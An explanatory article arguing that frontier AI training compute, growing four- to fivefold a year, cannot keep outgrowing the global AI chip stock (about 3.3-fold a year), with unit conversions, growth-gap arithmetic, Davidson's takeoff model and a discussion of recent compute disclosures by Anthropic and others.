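# Why frontier training runs cannot keep outgrowing the total AI compute stock

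## Training compute, the compute stock and how each is measured

Training an AI model means running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, billions of them in a large language model, until its outputs improve. The largest models are trained on many thousands of specialised chips at once. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform to train it. For the largest models of their time, this total has grown by a factor of four to five a year, according to *Training compute of frontier AI models* by the research organisation Epoch AI. The compute stock, which is the combined computing power of all the AI chips in the world, has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, as Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

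A training run can use at most the whole stock, so the two growth rates cannot both continue forever. How long they can continue depends on the share of the stock that the largest runs already use. Calculating that share requires converting units, because training compute is an amount of computation and the stock is measured as a speed.

### Operations and operations per second

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. Computing power is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so training compute relates to computing power as distance relates to speed. The notation is easy to misread because chipmakers write "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second, while many researchers write "FLOPs" for a total number of operations.

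Getting from the rate to the amount takes a length of time and a utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak that does useful training work. Take the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. At its launch NVIDIA (2022) gave a preliminary peak of about 1,000 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, or 10^15 operations a second. Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose utilisation is 35%. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one H100 in one year performs

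10^15 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

The same calculation can convert a model's training compute into a number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Dividing by 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount one H100 delivers in a year, gives roughly 45,000 H100s running for a year, or 180,000 running for three months. These figures are illustrative and don't describe how xAI trained the model. The number of chips a run tied up can't be worked out from its FLOP alone, because it also depends on how long the run lasted.

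The 35% utilisation figure is an assumption, and there is little evidence for any particular value. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it broke the growth of training compute into its causes, and they showed a slight upward trend of about 1.1 times a year. An H100 would produce 0.95 × 10^22 FLOP a year at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10^22 at 40%, so a plausible error here is small compared with some of the others below.

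### Adding up different chips

The stock includes several generations of Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and others, which differ considerably in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, adds them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

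A chip stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. With fewer bits, it calculates faster but less precisely. Nvidia's chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format because it understands that the industry now widely uses it for inference (running a trained model to answer users or do tasks) and that major labs also train in it.

The choice of precision barely affects the relative speed of most pairs of chips, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of both. It matters more for older chips such as the A100, the H100's predecessor, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode. In Nvidia's comparison, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 when both use 16-bit numbers, and 6.4 times as fast when the H100 uses 8-bit floating point and the A100 stays at 16-bit. A million A100s therefore count as about 310,000 H100e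 on the first comparison and 160,000 on the second. Epoch AI's rule gives the higher figure because it also accepts 8-bit integers, which the A100 supports.

The format matters much more when someone converts the stock back into operations. One H100e is 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10^15 in 8-bit. Measuring a training run in 16-bit operations and the stock in 8-bit operations therefore makes the run look half as large, relative to the stock, as it is.

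Quoted chip speeds can differ by another factor of two depending on whether they assume "sparsity", a feature that speeds up networks whose zeros fall in a regular pattern by skipping the arithmetic on them. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which documents the chips in the university's computing cluster, lists 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 for 8-bit, and notes that both figures assume sparsity and halve without it. Epoch AI counts only "dense" operations, which don't use the feature. The H100's sparse 8-bit figure is four times its dense 16-bit figure.

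H100e also measures only a chip's peak speed. Memory and the links between chips matter a great deal for inference, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e can therefore badly understate growth in inference capacity. It is the natural unit for training compute, which is a count of operations, though two fleets with equal H100e may still achieve different utilisation.

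### Stock, additions and chips in operation

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they have sold, so the stock is an estimate. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's reported quarterly revenue, splits it among chip models using management's commentary, and divides by an estimated price per chip. In a rare disclosure, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the totals through October 2025, excluding China, at 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its H200 update) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is fairly close given that Epoch AI has to guess what large customers paid. For most estimates in the database, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is least confident in its numbers for Amazon.

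An error of that size affects the estimated level of the stock much more than its growth. If the estimates were 30% too low every year, the growth factor would still be correct.

The stock is the running total of additions, which are the computing power of the chips newly delivered in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock grew faster because additions had jumped about sixfold in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate, and for some years after such a jump, new deliveries are large relative to the existing stock. For example, if a stock of 2 units receives 5 units in the first year, 12.5 in the second and 31 in the third, additions grow 2.5-fold each year, while the stock grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold. If additions keep growing by a steady factor,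 the stock's growth factor moves towards it, so growth in additions is the better early sign of how fast the stock will grow.

Chips also wear out or become too costly to run, and Epoch AI does not subtract them from its count. This makes little difference while the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, and in a stock that grows 3.3 times a year, chips more than three years old make up under 3% of the total. If the stock grew 1.5 times a year, chips that old would make up about 30% of all the compute ever delivered, and a count that ignored retirements would overstate the working stock considerably.

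Cumulative sales overstate the compute in use because chips take time to install. Sales had reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, the chips in operation at that point were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure drops to about 12 million. The evidence on the length of the lag is mixed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to "within weeks" by late that year. But the lag between sale and use could be longer, because Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company receives anything, for example when it sells to a server manufacturer. Epoch AI uses one quarter as its reference case, which seems sensible.

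The lag has such a large effect only because the stock grows by about 10% a month. A lag of constant length doesn't change the growth factor, since the operating stock then follows the curve of sales a few months behind. If the lag shrinks, as CoreWeave's did, the operating stock can grow faster than sales for a while.

### What the chips are doing

Most AI chips are not training a frontier model at any given moment. Some rank posts and advertisements on social networks, some run smaller models, and the companies that build the leading models divide their chips among several jobs. These companies rent many of their chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. The relevant measure here is the compute it uses.

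A developer uses compute for inference and R&D. R&D compute includes the final training runs that produce the company's released models and everything that comes before them, such as small-scale trial runs, failed attempts and the generation of synthetic training data. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes the experimental part as researchers coming up with ideas and using compute to test which ones work. A company that gave every chip to one final run would have to switch off its products and stop testing ideas for the next run.

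OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving a larger share to R&D in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports of $4.1 billion for training models in 2025 and derives $2.7 billion for inference from the company's reported gross margin, a split of about 60 to 40. Neither breakdown separates final training runs from experiments, but each company's R&D compute sets an upper limit on the total compute of its final runs that year.

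A final run has stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

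Training compute should include both pre-training and post-training. Most older figures cover only pre-training, but for a long time the difference was small. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90–99% of the total at the time EU officials were drafting the AI Act. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning and generating data, which published counts often omit. A series that covers all of an early run but only the pre-training of a recent one will understate growth.

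It is therefore useful to check what a given number includes. Kaplan's article put most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 at under 10^26 FLOP, which is surprisingly low beside the estimate for Grok 4. The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, so it is not low because it counts only pre-training. backslashN (2026) cites a clarification on Twitter to this effect in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

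### Growth factors and doubling times

Forecasters quote growth in several forms. A growth factor of 3.3 a year means that the quantity at the end of a year is 3.3 times what it was at the start, an increase of 230%. To turn a yearly growth factor *g* into a doubling time, count how many doublings fit into a year, which is ln *g* / ln 2, and divide twelve months by that:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*.

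For *g* = 3.3 the doubling time is 7.0 months, the figure in the title of Emberson's article. When growth is reported over *n* years, the yearly factor is the *n*th root of the total factor, not the total divided by *n*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over two years, 2024 and 2025, so its yearly growth factor was about √17, or 4.1.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
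|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, upper figure | 5 | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| Frontier training compute, lower figure | 4 | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| Compute stock since 2022 | 3.3 | 7.0 months | 23 months |
| Quarterly additions since 2024 | 2.5 | 9.1 months | 30 months |

Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, and compute that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold. The difference is small over one year but large over three. In three years, training compute grows 64-fold at fourfold a year and 125-fold at fivefold a year, while a stock growing 3.3-fold a year grows 36-fold.

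## Why a training run cannot outgrow the stock forever

A frontier training run uses only part of the world's AI chips, so its compute can grow faster than the stock for some years. The developer can give the run a larger share of the chips, let it run longer or get more useful work out of each chip. All three have limits, and how soon developers reach them depends heavily on how much faster training compute grows than the stock.

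### Four factors that multiply

To estimate a model's training compute from its hardware, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) multiplies training time, number of chips, peak speed per chip and utilisation. The number of chips times their peak speed is the computing power of the cluster, and the cluster is some fraction of the stock. So

training compute = stock × share of chips × duration × utilisation.

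This is an identity, true of every run whatever happens to chip sales or AI budgets. Take a stock of 10 million H100e, which can perform 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A run that occupies 3% of it for 10^7 seconds (nearly four months) at 35% utilisation performs

10^22 FLOP/s × 0.03 × 10^7 s × 0.35 ≈ 10^27 FLOP.

Multiplying a training run's share of the chips by its duration in years gives its share of the stock's yearly compute. A run that uses 3% of the chips for about a third of a year uses roughly 1% of the compute the stock could supply in a year at the same utilisation. This measure is more convenient here because it rises whether the developer adds chips or extends the run.

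Training compute is the product of the stock, the share, the duration and the utilisation, so its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs. If the share, duration and utilisation stay constant, training compute grows exactly as fast as the stock. For it to grow faster, the product of those three must grow each year by the growth gap, which is the growth factor of training compute divided by that of the stock. With training compute growing fivefold a year and the stock 3.3-fold, the growth gap is about 1.5.

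Epoch AI tested this kind of multiplication on frontier models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Those rates multiply to only 3.6, less than the growth in training compute, but missing records mean that each rate is based on a different set of models. Among models with all three records, the product grew 4.27-fold a year and directly measured training compute grew 4.17-fold, a difference well within the margin of error.

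Longer runs may explain most of the recent gap. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If training compute grew fivefold a year and the stock 3.3-fold, the share of chips and utilisation together contributed only 1.08-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold, the share of chips would have fallen. These growth rates cover different models and years, so the split is rough. But if runs stop getting longer, either the share of chips will have to rise much faster than it has, or growth in training compute will slow.

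Forecasters use the same arithmetic for whole companies. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, giving the company 3.4 times as much compute each year. By December 2027, the stock would have grown roughly tenfold and the share fourfold, so the company's compute would have grown about 40-fold. About a third of the company's doublings come from its rising share, which cannot grow forever because it cannot exceed 100%.

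### The premises and how well they hold

The argument has four premises:

1. A training run uses chips that are in the stock.
2. It cannot use more than all of them.
3. Its duration has an upper limit.
4. Its utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

Together they limit training compute to a fixed multiple of the stock. If training compute keeps growing by a larger factor than the stock, it must eventually reach that limit. From then on, it can grow no faster than the stock.

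The first premise leaves out the world's many processors besides AI chips. Even if someone could train a frontier model on them, they would raise the ceiling only once, and it would still grow only as fast as the total hardware. In 2022 Drew Lohn, of the research centre CSET, estimated what these processors could do in a year of non-stop work at perfect utilisation. *Takeoff speeds report*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives Lohn's figures as about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for separate graphics processors and 2 × 10^29 once the slower processors in phones and similar devices are included. Davidson thought these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025, totalling 20 million H100e, could perform about 6 × 10^29 FLOP a year in 16-bit arithmetic, three times Lohn's larger figure.

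A training run cannot use more than 100% of the world's AI compute, and the practical ceiling is far lower because the other chips belong to competitors, serve customers or run experiments. Davidson guesses that the largest run could realistically take about 10% of the world's yearly compute, for example by using 30% of the world's compute for four months, and calls even this "somewhat aggressive". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, likewise cuts its estimate of the world's compute tenfold because not all of it could go to AI training. There is little evidence for either number. The true ceiling could well be 5% or 30%, but that would change only when the slowdown must come.

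The premise about duration looks the weakest. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, which frontier runs would reach around 2027 on the current trend. But a developer might escape the limit by updating one model for years without declaring the run finished.

Training for longer would not help much while the stock is growing fast, because most of the chips are new. If a stock has grown by a steady factor *g* a year, all the computation it has ever done equals what it can now do in 1 / ln *g* years. For *g* = 3.3 that is 0.84 years, so a run that had used every AI chip in the world from the beginning would have done only as much computation as today's stock can do in ten months. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the figure is 13 months. An endless run gains more if the stock stops growing, but its total computation then rises by a fixed amount each year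 rather than a fixed factor.

Raising utilisation would help even less. Going from 35% to 100% would be a one-time gain that multiplies training compute by 2.9, and no real cluster gets near 100%. Lower precision raises the chips' peak throughput, but developers can halve the number of bits only a few times.

### How much time a rising share buys

Suppose a run now takes a share *s* of the world's yearly compute, and utilisation stays constant. If the growth gap is *G*, the share after *t* years is *s* × *G*^*t*. Setting this equal to the highest feasible share and solving for *t* gives the time left:

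years left = ln(highest feasible share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(growth gap).

The table shows the result for a share that rises from 1% to 10%. The starting value of 1% is a round number, not a measurement, and the 10% is Davidson's guess. The last column shows the extra time if the share could reach 20%.

| Training compute, growth per year | Stock, growth per year | Growth gap | Time from 1% to 10% | Time bought by one more doubling |
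|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.21 | 12 years | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.52 | 5.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.60 | 4.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 3.3 years | 1.0 year |

The rows with a stock growth of 2.5 deserve attention because Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have recently grown at that rate. If that continues, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

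When the gap is wide, raising the largest run's share of the stock delays the slowdown only briefly. At a gap of 2, doubling the share from 10% to 20% delays it by one year, and a second year requires another doubling, to 40%. Going from 10% to the entire stock would delay the slowdown by 3.3 years, compared with 12 years at a gap of 1.21. An error in the estimate of the present share also changes the time left. If the share is really 2%, one doubling has already been used, and the time left is shorter by the amount in the last column.

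When the two growth rates are close, small errors in them can matter even more. If training compute grows fourfold, lowering the stock's growth from 3.3-fold to 3.1-fold cuts the time left from 12 years to 9. The same 0.2 reduction, from 2.5 to 2.3, cuts it by only about four months if training compute grows fivefold. Calculating the time left involves dividing by the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. That logarithm is near zero when the rates are close, so a small error in either rate changes the result a lot.

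The measurements are far too imprecise to avoid this problem. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year for the stock's growth. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the time left ranges from 3.7 to 11.6 years. If it grows fourfold and the stock 4.1-fold, the gap is below 1, so the share falls and training runs never reach the ceiling. Any single date for the slowdown therefore assumes a particular gap, and that assumption probably affects the date more than anything else in the calculation.

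Companies' compute use, like that of single runs, cannot outgrow the world's stock forever. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their use quadruples every year while the stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, a training run can get a larger share only by taking compute those companies use for experiments and serving customers. The 2026 figures show no sign that this process has stopped. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, put the growth in compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI, when the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

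### Davidson's model of the share

Davidson had already built the share into a formal model by 2023. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published by the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, tracks the "effective compute" of the largest training run, meaning its physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Part of the calculation is a version of the identity:

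spending on the largest run = global spending on compute × fraction of global compute used by that run.

"Global spending" is a little misleading. In the full report, Davidson says it means something like the number of chips in the world, with computation per dollar standing in for computation per chip. Multiplying the two gives the stock's capacity, and the remaining fraction is close to what this argument calls the share of yearly compute.

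Davidson's fraction isn't quite the same, though. Its denominator is the work the chips could do in a year at perfect utilisation. In his example, a run uses 30% of the chips for four months, which makes 10% only if the run also has perfect utilisation. At 35% utilisation, it would do just 3.5% of what the chips could do in a year. His model's central estimate also counts graphics processors of all kinds, including those in gaming computers, so a run is a smaller fraction of that pool than of AI chips alone.

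In July 2022 Davidson thought the fraction could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He expected this remaining room for growth to shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030, as training budgets rose faster than chip supply. He estimated very roughly that the fraction had grown about 4.5-fold a year between 2012 and 2018, far faster than any growth gap in the table above. Such fast growth was possible because the training runs of 2012 were tiny.

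In the summary, the fraction grows about threefold a year once governments and companies recognise AI's economic potential, until it reaches a cap. The summary also gives a growth rate of 72%, which doesn't match. Davidson's rates are continuous, so 72% means growth by a factor of e^0.72, or about 2.1, each year, and threefold growth needs a rate of 110%. The full report uses 75% in some places and 110% in others. A tenfold rise in the fraction takes 3.1 years at 75% and 2.1 years at 110%.

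In a simplified version of the model without AI automation, effective compute grows about fivefold a year until the fraction reaches its cap, and about 2.5-fold a year afterward. These rates happen to match the 5 and 2.5 in the table, but Davidson's figures include gains from better algorithms. Without those gains, his central growth rates imply that growth in physical training compute slows from about 3.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year.

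The 1.6 is also how fast Davidson expected the world's computing capacity to grow at that stage, before AI sped up chip design. The stock of AI chips has grown about twice as fast. Part of the difference is that he counted a broader pool of chips, but he also seems to have underestimated how quickly the industry could expand. This is a good reason to trust the model's structure more than its dates.

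Davidson worried less about the slowdown than about a possible sudden jump in the size of training runs before it. If powerful AI arrived while the largest run still used a tiny fraction of the world's chips, one company could buy most of a year's chip output and make its next run a hundred times larger. A jump that large would be impossible if the largest run already used nearly as big a fraction as it could. He notes the odd implication that scaling up early leaves less room for a sudden jump later.

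### If the stock speeds up

The most natural objection is that developers who want larger runs will pay for more chips, so chipmakers will produce more and the stock will grow faster than it has in the past.

The stock could certainly grow faster, which would push the date back a great deal. If the stock grew fourfold a year and training compute fivefold, a training run's share of the stock would take about ten years to rise from 1% to 10%, instead of 5.5. Faster deliveries would also show up in the stock quickly. If additions had been growing 2.5-fold a year along with the stock and suddenly began to grow fivefold a year, the stock would grow fourfold in the first year and 4.75-fold in the second.

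But the limit would remain, because if training compute keeps growing faster than the stock by any fixed factor, a single run will eventually need the whole stock. If the stock's growth catches up completely, training compute is no longer outgrowing it. The premises also set no maximum on the stock's own growth, so any maximum has to come from factories, electricity and money. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies' growth converges with the industry's, keeping it at fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would bring spending to $8 trillion by 2030 and $64 trillion by 2033, well over half of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

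### What happens to training compute afterwards

Once a training run uses the largest feasible share of the compute stock, it can still grow as fast as the stock does. If growth in training compute slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 30 months instead of 17. Forecasts that extrapolate the old trend would be far off, but growth would still be fast by the standards of almost any other industry.

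Training compute would keep growing even if companies stopped raising their spending on chips. If chip deliveries stayed flat, a stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year would grow 1.6-fold in the first year and about 1.4-fold in the second, ignoring retired chips. Epoch AI gives similar reasons not to expect a "wall" in AI progress: the stock can keep growing for years on flat spending, chips will keep improving, and companies can develop new models with a fixed amount of compute.

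The slowdown could also be gradual, because each further increase in the share may be harder to arrange than the last, as developers have to outbid more users or take more chips from their own products. Suppose the stock grows 3.3-fold a year and the share of yearly compute grows 1.5-fold, then 1.3-fold, then 1.1-fold, then not at all. Training compute then grows by factors of 5, 4.3, 3.6 and 3.3, and it would be hard to say in which year the old trend ended. The formula for the time left assumes that training compute grows at the old rate until the share reaches its ceiling. It therefore gives the latest date to which the old trend could last for a given ceiling and stock, and growth may start to slow well before then.

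The identity doesn't include algorithmic progress. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, so models can improve faster than their training compute grows. Davidson treats software as a separate factor for this reason, and in his simplified model software keeps improving at the same pace after the fraction reaches its cap. Slower compute growth might also slow the research that produces better algorithms, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but that claim would need its own argument and evidence.

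## How fast frontier training compute has grown

The date of the slowdown can shift by several years depending on whether training compute grows fourfold or fivefold a year. Both rates come from Epoch AI, which fits trend lines to a database of published models. The evidence for them is good up to about mid-2025. Since then, the leading companies have disclosed too little to show whether the trend has continued, and some of what they have disclosed fits poorly with a steady fivefold rise.

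### From disclosed facts to a FLOP count

Developers seldom publish a FLOP count, so outsiders have to reconstruct it. If they know the hardware and the length of the run, they can multiply as in the last section. If they know the model, they can use its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of text it trained on, which developers count in tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

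training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters go into the formula.

This works well when a developer publishes the inputs. OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4, and other companies have become similarly secretive about their best models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable new models in 2023, of which only 44 have a compute estimate. The gaps probably matter most for frontier models, because companies have the strongest commercial reasons to withhold details about them.

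### Fitting the trend

Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if, at its release, it ranked among the ten models trained with the most compute. Only compute counts, so a very capable model trained with little compute doesn't qualify.

The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of each model's training compute, plotted against its release date. A slope of 0.62 a year in base-10 logarithms means compute grows by a factor of 10^0.62, or 4.2, each year. For frontier models of all kinds from 2010 to May 2024, a single line gives 5.3-fold growth a year. But Epoch AI found that two lines meeting around 2018 fit much better, with growth after the bend slowing to 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). The bent line scored better than the single line in all 1,000 random resamples of the models, on a measure of fit that includes a penalty for extra parameters.

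The recent growth rate is less certain than that suggests. A fit that lets the trend jump as well as bend in 2018 is almost as good and gives recent growth of 4.8-fold. Epoch AI also left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. With them included, the bent line gives only 3.3-fold growth, because these two very large early runs raise the level from which later growth starts. Leaving them out seems right for a question about language models, but it is uncomfortable that two systems can change the estimate so much.

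| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest of any kind | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| The same, allowing a jump in 2018 | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.8 | 3.8–6.0 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 | 2.8–4.1 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |
| Frontier language models, later estimate | since 2020 | 5 | 4–6 |

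Epoch AI now leads with the later estimate. In November 2026, its *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave fivefold annual growth since 2020 and put the total rise in training compute among the five largest language models at about 10,000-fold. The interval of 4 to 6 widens as growth compounds. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold annual growth by nearly 8,000.

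Training compute for language models as a whole grew even faster, about 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. Epoch AI attributes most of this to catching up. Early language models used little compute compared with the largest AI systems of their day, and growth slowed around 2020 once they reached the frontier. Something similar may explain the bend in 2018. Before then, experiments used a tiny fraction of the hardware researchers could get, and going beyond about 10^22 FLOP took large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible but isn't confident in it, though it fits Davidson's estimate of how fast the largest run's share rose before 2018.

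As a check, Epoch AI extended the trend forward from GPT-3. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would reach 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. For December 2023 the prediction is 4 to 8 × 10^25, and the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra is 5 × 10^25. These matches are reassuring, but the predictions aren't true forecasts because the growth rates came partly from the same models. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to allow for growth of anywhere from threefold to sevenfold a year.

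### The largest known run

The first model in Epoch AI's database above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest known run grew about 1,700-fold in just over five years, or 4.3-fold a year. So the trend held until mid-2025, with growth towards the lower end of the range.

In September 2026, fourteen months later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. On the old trend, the record should have risen five- to sevenfold by then, and the largest run should reach about 3.5 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. A record lasting this long needs explaining, although the September list may have been a little out of date. It gave the largest known data centre as about 700,000 H100e, less than half the figure *Trends in AI* gave six weeks later.

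Secrecy is one explanation. Epoch AI's database covers only publicly known models, which may be released well after they are trained, and a model with no disclosed inputs can't set a record. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across scenarios. A developer could have trained a model with several times Grok 4's compute without leaving enough evidence for an estimate.

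The other explanation is that developers stopped making their runs so much larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 did not keep that pace, which would have required about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. OpenAI had already tried a bigger pre-trained model, GPT-4.5, that February, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

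A smaller pre-training run does not necessarily mean less total training compute, because reinforcement learning also uses compute. But there is no public figure showing that reinforcement learning made up the difference for GPT-5.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The most direct recent evidence is Kaplan's statement on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that many took considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, said much the same on X, according to a Chinese-language article by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

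Grok 3 had passed 10^26 nearly two years earlier, and under the old trend the largest run of late 2026 would be at least 35 times larger. Evidently a company can build some of the world's best models without record-breaking runs. Kaplan says capabilities have grown mainly because of algorithmic progress.

But the statement doesn't show that the largest runs have stopped growing. Kaplan uses "frontier" to refer to what models can do, while Epoch AI uses it for the runs with the most compute. A Claude model under 10^26 FLOP might not be in Epoch AI's top ten, and another company's runs could have kept to the trend.

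The word "most" also matters, because the limit set by the stock concerns only the very largest runs, and "most" may leave those out. In a reply to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about AI hardware and training costs, pointed out that the statement leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above 10^26. He thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5, and that the models below 10^26 are likely Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Mythos Preview, offers some independent support. It names a scale-up in training compute as a likely factor, although Anthropic itself credits human research.

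Kaplan's figure also covers only released models. The charts in his article end with three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 notes a large drop in pre-training loss for the November model.

Counting one model at a time can also understate the compute needed to produce it. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on the outputs of Mythos 5, a technique called distillation. If so, the smaller model's own FLOP count could be low only because a much larger run came first.

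The claim that public estimates run too high is harder to dismiss, as Nesov's revision of his own estimate shows. He had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on a guess of 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter (6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^26). After Kaplan's article, he moved to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP. He had inferred the model's size largely from the cost of serving it, and a smaller model fit the same costs if he assumed that Anthropic's chips run at lower utilisation. The public evidence was therefore compatible with two estimates that differ by a factor of four.

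Part of that fall comes from Nesov's switch from counting 8-bit operations to counting 16-bit ones, which take about twice as long on an H100. Measured in hardware, his estimate only halved, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000.

As with the stock, errors like this would distort the measured trend only if they had grown over time. If the 2020 estimates were right and the latest ones, five and a half years later, were three times too high, the true growth rate would be about 4.1-fold a year instead of fivefold. That would narrow the growth gap, but training compute would still have grown faster than the stock's 3.3-fold a year.

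For the years after Grok 4, a similar error could change whether the largest training run appears to have outgrown the stock. Nesov tentatively supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He says Anthropic has delayed pre-training of a larger model to January 2027, and he guesses that model's compute at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If it came out in mid-2027 and set the record for training compute, the largest run would have grown only about 1.7-fold a year since Grok 4, more slowly than the stock. But another company could easily have trained something bigger in the meantime, and these figures are one person's guesses, though nobody outside the companies has much better ones.

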